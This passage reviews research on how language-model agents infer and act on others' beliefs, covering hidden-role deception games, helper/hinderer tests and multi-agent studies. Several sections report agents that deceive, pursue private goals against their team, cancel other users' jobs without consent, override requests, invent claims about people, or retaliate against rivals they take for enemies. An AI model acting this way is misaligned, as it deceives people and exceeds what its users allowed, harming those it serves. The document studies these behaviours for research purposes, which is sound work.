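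Persuasion matters too. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a 2023 study of a similar game, *Hoodwinked*, in which stronger models deceived more effectively mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion, while their actions changed less. Persuasion also helps honest players, since one who has identified both Spies will still lose if nobody believes her. A player who has identified neither Spy may win by voting with someone who has identified both.

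A single rating can hide these differences. On Clocktower Radio, another informal ranking for Blood on the Clocktower, the top two models in an early table had ratings of 1747 and 1743. Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% as good and 58% as evil. These percentages are rough because they come from only 34 and 26 matches, but they suggest that the two models play quite differently.

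Researchers can measure players' judgement separately from whether they win by recording what they believe during the game. Mirakhor (2026) does this in AmongUs-X, a benchmark with 21 families of models and more than 8,700 games. The program records every model's beliefs at fixed points in each meeting, and detection, deception and influence over others are measured separately. A Crewmate who suspects the right player can then get credit even if the players eject somebody else.

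## When the model itself must help or hinder

In August 2026, *Belief Without Behavior* introduced MOSAIC, a simpler test than a hidden-role game. It gives a model one piece of information that somebody else needs and has the model help or hinder that person.

### A treasure in one of two boxes

Two agents, Marie and the Participant, stand in a virtual room with a light brown box and a dark brown box. One box contains money. Marie knows which one, and the Participant has ten rounds to find out. In each round Marie moves, turns or stands still, with a facial expression, and then the Participant does the same. In rounds 3, 6 and 9 he also asks her a question and she answers. After the last round, the box nearer to him opens. He gains a point if it contains the money and loses one if it is empty. If he is equally far from both boxes, neither opens and he scores nothing. The same model apparently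 controls both agents.

Marie should help the Participant in the half of the trials where her score equals his, and hinder him in the other half, where her score is the reverse of his. The model infers which case applies from a list of numbers describing Marie's state of mind, such as a 50% preference for the Participant and a −42% preference for the dark box. Under the prompt's instructions, she should help him if her preference for him is positive and "may mislead" him if it is negative.

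The researchers also vary how far Marie should think about the Participant's mind. At level 0 she acts on her own preferences without considering how he will interpret her behaviour. At level 1 she considers his beliefs and tries to influence them. This gives four conditions, with 50 trials each.

A model's score is the share of trials that end as the researchers predict. A helper at either level should lead the Participant to the money, and a hinderer at level 1 should lead him to the empty box. A hinderer at level 0 should fail to hinder him, because she likes the box with the money and walks up to it, which shows him where the money is. A model therefore scores for successful hindering in only one of the four conditions.

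This prediction assumes that the model understands level 0 as the researchers do. Their prompt for the conversations says that somebody at level 0 doesn't suspect others and believes them even when they lie. That description doesn't rule out Marie lying herself, so a model that took it literally could mislead the Participant, and it would then lose the point.

### Scores for helping and hindering

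The researchers tested 11 vision-language models, one text-only model (Llama 3.1 8B) and their own program, PCM-LLM, which combines a language model with hand-built modules for emotion, planning and other people's beliefs. They published a full set of exact scores only for results that differed significantly from 50%. With 50 trials, any other score must lie between 36% and 64%, and the table gives that range.

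| | Help, level 0 | Help, level 1 | Hinder, level 0 | Hinder, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Finds money | Finds money | Finds money | Misses money |
| PCM-LLM | 90% | 84% | 92% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32% | 36–64% | 30% | 20% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 36–64% | 36–64% | 34% | 30% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 26% | 36–64% | 30% | 36–64% |
| InternVL3.5 1B | 36–64% | 36–64% | 36–64% | 28% |
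| Qwen3-VL 2B | 10% | 14% | 16% | 12% |
| LLaVA 13B | 10% | 16% | 8% | 14% |
| LLaVA 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, InternVL3.5 2B and 14B, MiniCPM-V 4.5 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 36–64% | 36–64% | 36–64% | 36–64% |

No vision-language model scored significantly above 50% in any condition. Neither the relation between the agents (helping or hindering) nor the level of reasoning significantly affected any model's score. PCM-LLM had its lowest score when Marie had to deceive, but that difference could be due to chance.

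In most trials with the two LLaVA models and the smallest Qwen model, the Participant never got closer to one box than to the other. Such trials count as failures, so these models' scores, the lowest of all, don't mean that they kept choosing the wrong box. The same thing probably lowered some of the other scores. InternVL 8B scored 34% and 30% in the two hindering conditions in the main results, but 46% and 40% in a separate comparison. The figures would agree if the comparison left out trials in which neither box opened, about a quarter of the total. In the remaining trials, the outcome was close to chance.

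The researchers also tested only small models, excluding closed models and any with more than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and they tested no people. PCM-LLM's success shows that the task is possible, but PCM-LLM had an advantage because the list of numbers given to every model closely resembles the format it uses internally.

### From a true statement to the wrong box

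For Marie's behaviour to affect the outcome, she has to give a clear signal and the Participant has to act on it. With most models, Marie did not give a clear signal. InternVL 14B usually had Marie move towards the money and look at it when she was helping, but the Participant's choice was almost unrelated to what she did.

The researchers measured this relation on a scale from −1, where he always chooses the opposite box to the one Marie indicates by gaze and movement, to 1, where he always follows her. PCM-LLM scored 0.90 when the hinderer was at level 0 and revealed where the money was, and −0.44 when she was at level 1 and trying to deceive him. In one of these deceptions, Marie walks up to the light box, which contains the money, but looks displeased and says she prefers the dark one, and he goes to the dark box.

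This measure doesn't include speech, and the researchers don't report how often the Participant went to the box that Marie named. He responded differently in two sample trials where Marie was helpful. With MiniCPM, Marie turns towards the correct box without approaching it, and the Participant ignores her until she tells him where the money is, then goes there. With Qwen3-VL 8B, Marie correctly tells him that the money is in the light box and he acknowledges it, but his recorded preference for either box stays at zero and his only step is towards the dark one. He took the same step in other trials wherever the money was, so it was probably a habit.

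A model that makes this mistake fails to act on information, rather than failing to work out what another agent believes or wants. Marie's answer was true and the Participant repeated it, but he did not move accordingly. The picture of the room may also have hurt performance. When the researchers gave InternVL 8B a blank image instead, Marie moved towards the money much more consistently in one of the helping conditions, perhaps because the model also had everyone's position in text.

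Training two InternVL models to copy PCM-LLM's individual moves did not fix this. Both became worse at helping, while the 8B version improved from about 40% to 70% at misleading the Participant. But after the training, the Participant tended in every condition to choose the box opposite the one Marie indicated. This makes honest help fail and makes a hinderer look successful even without deception.

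### Reporting a belief and using it

Larger models can walk to the right cabinet, so their failures are better evidence of how they use beliefs. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on tasks in a simulated house, usually with three agents. Each agent knows something the others don't, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. A task succeeds if the objects end up as the goal requires, for example with a bowl on the right table. Afterwards the agents answer questions about one another's beliefs, such as what state a teammate thinks the fridge is in.

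Juneja and colleagues first tried each task with every secret revealed to all the agents, and discarded the tasks that the agents still failed. Failures on the remaining tasks should therefore have more to do with who knows what than with finding or carrying objects. The tasks are split into a standard set and a hard set. The table gives average success over three attempts. A few attempts never ran, and these count as failures.

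| | Standard: task | Standard: belief questions | Hard: task | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
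| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three attempts, and the average completion rate was 5.2%. Juneja and colleagues contrast the 0% with the 45% average on belief questions and conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use it. The 5.2% is the better figure to compare with the 45%, because both are averages, while the 0% counts only tasks completed three times in a row. The gap between the two averages is still 40 points.

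On the standard set, the models did about as well at the tasks as at the questions, and both Gemini models did better at the tasks. The way the hard set was made may explain why its results differ. An AI agent wrote all the tasks, using earlier ones as examples. For the hard set, 90% of its examples were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This pushed the agent towards tasks that were hard to carry out, but not towards difficult belief questions, and the models answered more than twice as many belief questions correctly on the hard set as on the standard set.

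The questions also come at the end, so a right answer doesn't show that the agent knew the fact early enough to act on it.

In one failure, an agent knows that a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43. A teammate who doesn't know this guesses cabinet 40 and sends the third agent there with the frame. The first agent spends 15 turns on other jobs before it mentions the right cabinet, and by then it is too late. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the first agent failed to foresee the guess. It may also have known that its teammates needed the number and put off telling them.

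They checked 40 failures by hand and traced 37 to problems of this general kind, such as late messages, messages to the wrong agent, and requests to a teammate who could not enter the room. In eight cases, an agent did something and never told the teammate who needed to know. The diagnosis is less certain in these cases, because a task can succeed without such a report if the objects are in place.

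### A fridge that should be open and closed

In half of the tasks in EnactToM, agents have private goals besides the shared one. These tasks are called "mixed-motive", but having private goals is different from having a mixed attitude.

Private goals did not consistently make the tasks harder. On the standard set, the models averaged 21.6% on cooperative tasks and 15.1% on mixed-motive ones, but most of that difference comes from Gemini Pro, which scored 53.0% on the former and 22.2% on the latter. On the hard set, the averages were 5.2% and 5.3%. Judging from the percentages, each set of results covers only 22 cooperative and 18 mixed-motive tasks, so the models' individual differences are mostly noise.

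Juneja and colleagues write that the private goals don't directly conflict with the shared goal, but in some of their examples agents have opposed aims. In one, the team wants the fridge open, but one agent privately wants it closed, tells the others it will close it, and does so. In another task, two agents with the same private goal reveal it in their first messages.

Juneja and colleagues treat both examples as failures to predict how teammates would respond, because an agent that reveals its plan makes it easy for the others to block it. That is fair if the agent was trying to win, but an agent that wanted to settle the conflict would also have mentioned it at once. An agent that closed the fridge by careful deception would also have lowered the team's score, because the task succeeds only if the fridge is open. A low score could therefore reflect either poor understanding of teammates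 or loyalty to a private goal.

### Agents that work for different people

Conflicts like the one over the fridge also arise without anyone designing them, when people send their own agents to share something. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined this using five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios. No agent had instructions to hinder another, but whatever one user got could leave less for the rest.

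In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent and a list of jobs to run overnight, on a shared budget too small for all the jobs. In another, four programmers want their changes merged into the same codebase before a deadline that leaves time for only some of them. A third environment is a fully booked clinic where agents must find room for urgent patients and rebook those they displace. In the last, agents put together a group order or a booking, and one user has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

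Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of agents that could message one another with a single agent that served everybody. The table gives the results for two Claude models. The budget and codebase figures are shares of the best achievable value, and the clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which both patients got suitable appointments.

| | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best fix |
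|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent with 4 or 8 users |
| Budget, Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | Better than one agent with 4 or 8 users |
| Codebase, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Codebase, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 97% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% | 91.8% |

With group orders, the single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

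The single agent has access to every request, serves all the users equally, and doesn't need to exchange messages or guess what other agents know. Its advantage could therefore come from better information, a different incentive or a simpler procedure, and the fixes help to distinguish these explanations.

For the budget, the fix was to add an agent that had no jobs of its own, directed the others, and had instructions to create the most value. For the codebase, the agents learned the release manager's order of priority and dropped the lowest-priority change. Both fixes gave the agents a common goal that their users had not given them, and somebody to pursue it, but did not make them better at inferring what others were thinking. Without a leader, many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10% did.

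In the budget scenarios, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without their consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so hindering one user could help the group. An agent that interfered may have understood whose job it was stopping.

The clinic is the clearest case of agents having the facts but failing to act on them. In some scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 failed to book a patient in time, some agent had all the facts in 80% of cases, and the agent handling the patient had them in 57%. Opus 5 often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Missing information mattered more for Sonnet 5, since one agent had all the facts in only 47% of such cases. The most effective fix was to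 tell agents to book urgent patients the same day, before ending the call, and to act on relevant facts even if they came from another caller.

Messaging did not always help, either. In the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5's teams scored 81.0% without messaging and 69.5% with it on the scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues ran both ways.

### Unread requests, overrides and invented claims

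In the group orders, the agent that placed the order often did so before seeing the user's request. Somebody had sent the request to that agent in 94–99% of completed runs, but it had entered the agent's context before the order went through in only 47–67%. Agents could check out while messages were still waiting. They honoured the request in 56–68% of runs if they had seen it in time, and in 19–36% if they had not.

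Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders but blocked the agent from checking out until it had read its messages. This rescued 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs and 62.3% of Sonnet 5's. Rerunning the orders without the block rescued 45.5% and 30.3%, so the block itself accounts for roughly 30 percentage points. Allowing only one lead agent to check out made almost no difference, although leadership had worked well for the budget.

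An agent that has not read a request lacks the information it needs to infer what the user wants. The block fixes that without requiring any insight into other people. But a thoughtful assistant would suspect that its colleagues had something to say and check before paying, so the block also partly makes up for the agent's failure to infer this.

Agents that had the request in time still failed to honour it in about a third to nearly half of runs, so unread messages cannot be the whole explanation. Some of these failures may have come from overrides, in which an agent changed the order against somebody's request, for instance by removing a dish they wanted or adding one they had declined. At least one override occurred in 65–77% of runs, depending on the model. Written rules against overriding others improved the Claude teams' results, but the overrides continued.

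Agents also made claims about people that nothing they had seen supported, in 58% of Opus 5's runs and 53% of Sonnet 5's. An agent that attributes a wish to someone without evidence may have sincerely misunderstood that person, or it may have invented the wish to justify its own choice, which is a problem of honesty or incentive. The published rates don't separate these two cases, and they rely on Opus 5's judgments, which Paliskara and colleagues did not check against human ones. They also did not establish that either the overrides or the unsupported claims caused the worse outcomes.

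### Taking a rival for an enemy

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a clearer misunderstanding. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and retaliated.

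The assumption was false, because each agent was only following its own instructions, which happened to conflict with those of the other two. SIMPLE, the inverse-planning model for moving shapes, made a similar mistake when it classified a struggle over a ball as deliberate obstruction. Here the mistake had consequences, because an agent that retaliates gives the others a real reason to think it hostile.

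Some agents later worked out that the others had conflicting instructions, apologised and agreed on a truce. Mythos 5 ended 98% of its 120 runs this way, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Anthropic suspects the difference comes partly from whether a model considers other agents' goals and likely reactions.

But the agents' tasks would have conflicted even if they had understood one another from the start. Researchers could test how much the false belief about hostility mattered by telling every agent at the start that the others were honestly following different instructions. If the fighting stopped, that belief would have been its main cause, but if it continued, the agents would be fighting because each still had its own task to finish.

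## Competing explanations of the errors

Five explanations could account for the errors in these experiments. Models may misperceive who is where and who can hear whom. They may expect others to be honest and well-meaning. They may work out what somebody believes but fail to use it when predicting what that person will do. They may not follow the consequences of an act through a third agent. Or the tests themselves may produce part of the gap through answer formats, shortcuts and small templates.

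Several of these explanations can be true at once, even of a single model. But they predict different results when an experimenter changes only one thing about a scene.

| Explanation | Only the attitude changes | Only the number of agents changes | Text replaces images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | No change | More errors with each added agent | Far fewer errors |
| Expecting good will | More errors about hostile agents, mostly too kind | No change while everyone is friendly | No change |
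| Unused inferences | Right beliefs and wrong predictions under either attitude | No change if the beliefs stay equally easy to infer | Better perception, but the same gap between beliefs and predictions |
| Overlooked third agent | More errors about a hostile agent, but only where someone can pass information on | More errors from two agents to three, and again with longer chains | Little change |
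| Flaws in the test | A change only where the options, wording or shortcuts also change | A change only where a shortcut stops working | Any change may disappear after rescoring |

ToM-SSI comes closest to making these changes without altering anything else. It has two tasks that differ mainly in the agents' attitudes, and a text version of every scene. Most of the studies below isolate one explanation in a simpler setting, where no agent helps one and hinders another.

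### Misperceiving the scene

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) separated errors about what characters perceive from errors about what they believe. They gave eight models written scenes from two older tests, ToMi and FANToM, and asked which characters had perceived the information in each sentence. The models averaged 78% on ToMi and 93% on FANToM, and most did about equally well whether or not a character had a false belief.

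Jung and colleagues then gave the models the correct lists and asked what the characters believed, but the lists hardly helped. In FANToM conversations where somebody has a false belief, GPT-4o answered the whole set of questions correctly 1.7% of the time without the lists and 0.6% with them. When a program deleted every line that the character had not heard, GPT-4o's score rose to 57.1%, so it evidently did not disregard those lines on its own. Newer models have passed 60% on a rerun of FANToM without such help, so this weakness has at least shrunk.

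Misperception matters much more when models work from images. In *S3IT* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models explored a simulated home, talked to its guests and worked out a seating plan. The guests have wishes about where they sit, such as a view of the television, and whom they sit with, and some are in conflict with one another. The table gives scores out of 100, first when the models relied on what they saw and then when they received a correct description of the room.

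| | Own view of the room | Correct description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8 | 74.8 |
| o3 | 43.1 | 79.8 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 28.3 | 75.5 |

Three people averaged 84.7 on a sample of ten problems. On the same ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept guests in conflict apart almost as well as they did, scoring 89.3 to their 89.8, even though it relied on its own view of the room. The model could therefore handle a mixture of good and bad relations when the guests stated them openly. But a seating plan doesn't require predicting what one guest will do to another.

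How much correct perception helps depends on how spatial the problem is. In MuMA-ToM, where the main question is why someone spoke or moved an object, giving GPT-4o the true actions raised its score by less than three points.

Some perception errors involve another person's point of view. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) distinguishes level 1 perspective taking, which is judging whether someone can see a thing, from level 2, which is judging how it looks to them and which children master later. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests level 2 by asking what a monkey sees on a card that looks upside down from its side. In control experiments with 24 models, accuracy was 90.4% on whether the monkey's view differs from the camera's, 26.1% on rotating an image and 10.3% on what the monkey sees. About three quarters of the wrong answers in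 the main test described the camera's view.

These models could represent that views differ but could not carry out the rotation. This limitation would matter if Ruth told Kate to take the bus "on your left", but it can't explain the failures on ToM-SSI's percept questions, which only require judging whether two agents are close enough to talk.

### Expecting honesty and good will

Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements truthful regardless of whether they are. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, early language models judged 67% to 99% of statements truthful, depending on the prompt, while people judged 59% to 64% truthful.

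The bias has since become less uniform. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested eight models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Models trained to reason called 59.3% of the reviews truthful on average, compared with 71.0% for the other models, though DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called far more of them truthful than its ordinary model V3. Individual models ranged from 44.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 90.8% for GPT-4.1.

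The setting can reverse the bias. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge recordings of people. It classed 71.7% of statements about friends as true, but classed more than three quarters of the people answering questions about cheating as liars. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*, reports that in one of the 12 experiments the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. A model whose judgments depend on the setting in this way might well accept false directions in a quiet household and reject an honest detective in a game of Mafia.

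Some models may be judging plausibility instead of honesty. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined the reasons a Mistral model gave for its verdicts. The model mostly assessed whether a text was factually plausible and rarely considered whether the writer meant to deceive. Such a model would be easily fooled by someone who deceives with true statements, like the mafioso who correctly named Diana as a villager.

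Researchers disagree about why models expect kindness, which is separate from expecting honesty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, had models answer survey questions in the role of real respondents. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the models' answers were on average 0.027 kinder or more socially approved than the respondents' own. Li and colleagues also compared base versions of Qwen2.5, which had only learned to predict text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning increased the bias at four of the five model sizes tested.

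This only weakly supports the idea that training models to be helpful makes them misread hostile people. Most models showed almost no shift in what Li and colleagues call benevolent interpretation, the category closest to that idea. The bias was also smaller when a model predicted somebody else's answer than when it played that person, so it may affect models more when they have to act as a hinderer than when they have to recognise one. Even when Li and colleagues rewrote the respondents as malicious, the three models they tested never became less prosocial than the human average.

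Evidence from games points to the original training text instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3 8B leaned almost entirely towards cooperating and that instruction tuning weakened this tendency. This result comes from only one small model, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reported cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%, which are hard to reconcile with a cooperative bias common to all models.

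How a model plays is also a poor guide to what it expects of others. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested expectations directly in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They had 120 pairs of base and tuned models predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games such as bargaining. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games, the tuned model predicted better about four times as often as the base model.

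Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning pulls predictions towards how people ought to act and away from habits such as retaliation. In the single-round games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Acting as one "ought" in this sense can be unkind, since the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma is for both players to betray each other.

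The evidence is thin because none of these studies compares how well base and tuned models judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. On the text version of ToM-SSI, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse when a friendly speaker became hostile, as this explanation predicts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. When Anthropic had Claude agents rewrite the same program, the agents made the opposite mistake and took honest rivals for saboteurs.

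### Inferring a belief without using it

Each of the 1,147 stories in SimpleToM, a test by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two options. The table shows some of the 21 models in the latest version of the paper.

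| | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Reasoning models generally did better, but none closed the gap. Scores improved more when the next prompt included the model's own answer about awareness. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, while GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement.

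Instructions to think step by step had less effect, and one of GPT-4o's answers suggests why. In the scenario, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o started with the snake, reasoned about how the neighbour would react "upon knowing or suspecting" that it was there, and predicted a call to animal control. Its answer never addressed whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

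*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* found that small models also have more ability than they normally use. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Showing it an answered question from a similar story worked about as well (66.0%) but lowered its score on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. The model may have copied a pattern in the answers without connecting it to what the character knew.

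A model that fails to act on another agent's belief may lack the skill, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the belief in a form that doesn't affect its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out these possibilities and proposes an experiment with Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which researchers would alter the model's internal representation of another player's belief during play and see whether its moves changed. In stories like Mary's, reminders work, which favours the explanation that the model has the skill but doesn't use it unprompted.

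The problem also appears in simulated conversations. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) had one character ask another to open a window and varied which of them knew that the handle was broken. GPT-4o-mini often chose a reply or action that did not fit what the characters knew. But it also had to recognise indirect requests and irony, so some of these errors may come from trouble understanding language more than from trouble tracking beliefs.

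Several models show this pattern on ToM-SSI's mixed task, where they correctly identified what the rival lacked but still predicted the wrong message. Unused inferences cannot explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's results on the unheard conversation, where its predictions were mostly right but its belief inferences were wrong. Researchers could add Gu and colleagues' reminder to the mixed task. If a model still chose the wrong message after being reminded of its correct belief inference, the error would come from another step, perhaps the relay.

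Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, addresses a related question, which is when a system should reason about other minds in the first place. In his model, it does so if

λ₁ × IA + λ₂ × (1 − AT) + λ₃ × |RS − 1| > θ

IA is how unequally the agents share information. AT is how easily the system can find its best move by analysis alone, and RS is its strategic skill divided by its estimate of the opponent's. The three λs are weights and θ is a threshold, but Gurney does not specify their values. A second rule then determines whether the system accepts or discards the result of its reasoning.

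The model covers a single encounter between two agents, and Gurney has not yet tested it. It has no variable for attitude, so a switch from friend to enemy should not change the amount of reasoning about minds unless it also changes the stakes or the difficulty of the problem. Gurney counts the number of agents as part of a conflict's complexity. Greater complexity lowers AT but also makes acceptance less likely. If language models worked this way, adding a third agent would make them consider other minds more often, but also disregard their own conclusions about them more often. Researchers could look for both effects in models' written reasoning.

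### Following consequences through a third agent

A question about many nested beliefs can be easy to answer. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched someone move a cake, and all know that the others watched. Then the answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is where it was moved. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang et al., 2026) therefore measures difficulty by the number of separate events needed to work out the chain of beliefs. One event might determine what Amy thinks, an earlier one what she thinks Ben thinks, and so on.

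HOPTOM is a set of 1,000 questions in which every level depends on a different event. The models answered directly, without instructions to reason step by step.

| Levels of belief | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
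| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

Three of the four models show their largest drop from one level to two. People also found the questions hard, averaging 33.3% overall and about 9% on the two deepest levels, but they could not reread the stories.

When models went wrong, they often relied on the event that settled a shorter chain, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. You and colleagues got better results by having a language model record who had access to each event and who knew about that access, then having a program look up the answer. Average accuracy on the questions in story form rose from about 55% with step-by-step prompting to 76.6%. The program follows its rules exactly, so the remaining errors must come mainly from the language model's records. Models therefore had trouble both recording who knew what and following the chain.

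Stopping one step early resembles the relay error, but a relay is a chain of acts more than a chain of beliefs. At the bus stop, Ruth has to foresee that Kate will tell Owen, regardless of what Kate believes Owen thinks of her. HOPTOM includes deception, but its questions are about beliefs and never about whom someone wants to help. It shows that longer chains of belief are hard even when attitudes don't matter, but not that models overlook relays. Because each level adds an event as well as a belief, it also can't separate the effect of an extra agent from that of a longer story.

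Overlooking that a message was passed on also can't explain why GPT-4o did worse on ToM-SSI with an obstructive speaker than with a cooperative one, because neither task depends on a relayed message.

### Errors and successes that the test produces

You et al. also checked how many events the questions in older tests require. Only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions need two separate events, and only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in another test, Hi-ToM, need four. In 85% of those fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the answer to a simpler question or the object's actual location. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about beliefs nested across several agents.

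Shortcuts help people too. They scored 6.7% on HOPTOM's fourth-order questions but 41.7% on control questions that could be answered with simpler reasoning. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that several popular tests of theory of mind contain shortcuts. After the researchers removed the affected data, models trained to reason before answering handled altered versions of the stories better than models trained to give only the answer.

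How a test is run can also change scores, for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.6% on SimpleToM's judgement questions in Gu and colleagues' experiment and 26.2% in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. The model and the stories were the same, so the 28-point difference probably comes from the prompts or the scoring. That difference is larger than GPT-4o's drop on ToM-SSI when the speaker became hostile.

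Small templates also limit what can be inferred from a very low score. All of ToM-SSI's mixed scenes are versions of one problem, so a model that consistently fails them might still succeed in a scene that is built differently but gives the agents the same attitudes.

HOPTOM avoids several of these flaws. Its questions are not multiple-choice, and the researchers checked every one against the events that support it. Models still did badly, so faulty tests cannot be the whole explanation. But HOPTOM's stories come from only ten basic plots, and You and colleagues suspect that it also has a shortcut. The deepest belief usually depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right. This may be why GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better on five levels than on four.
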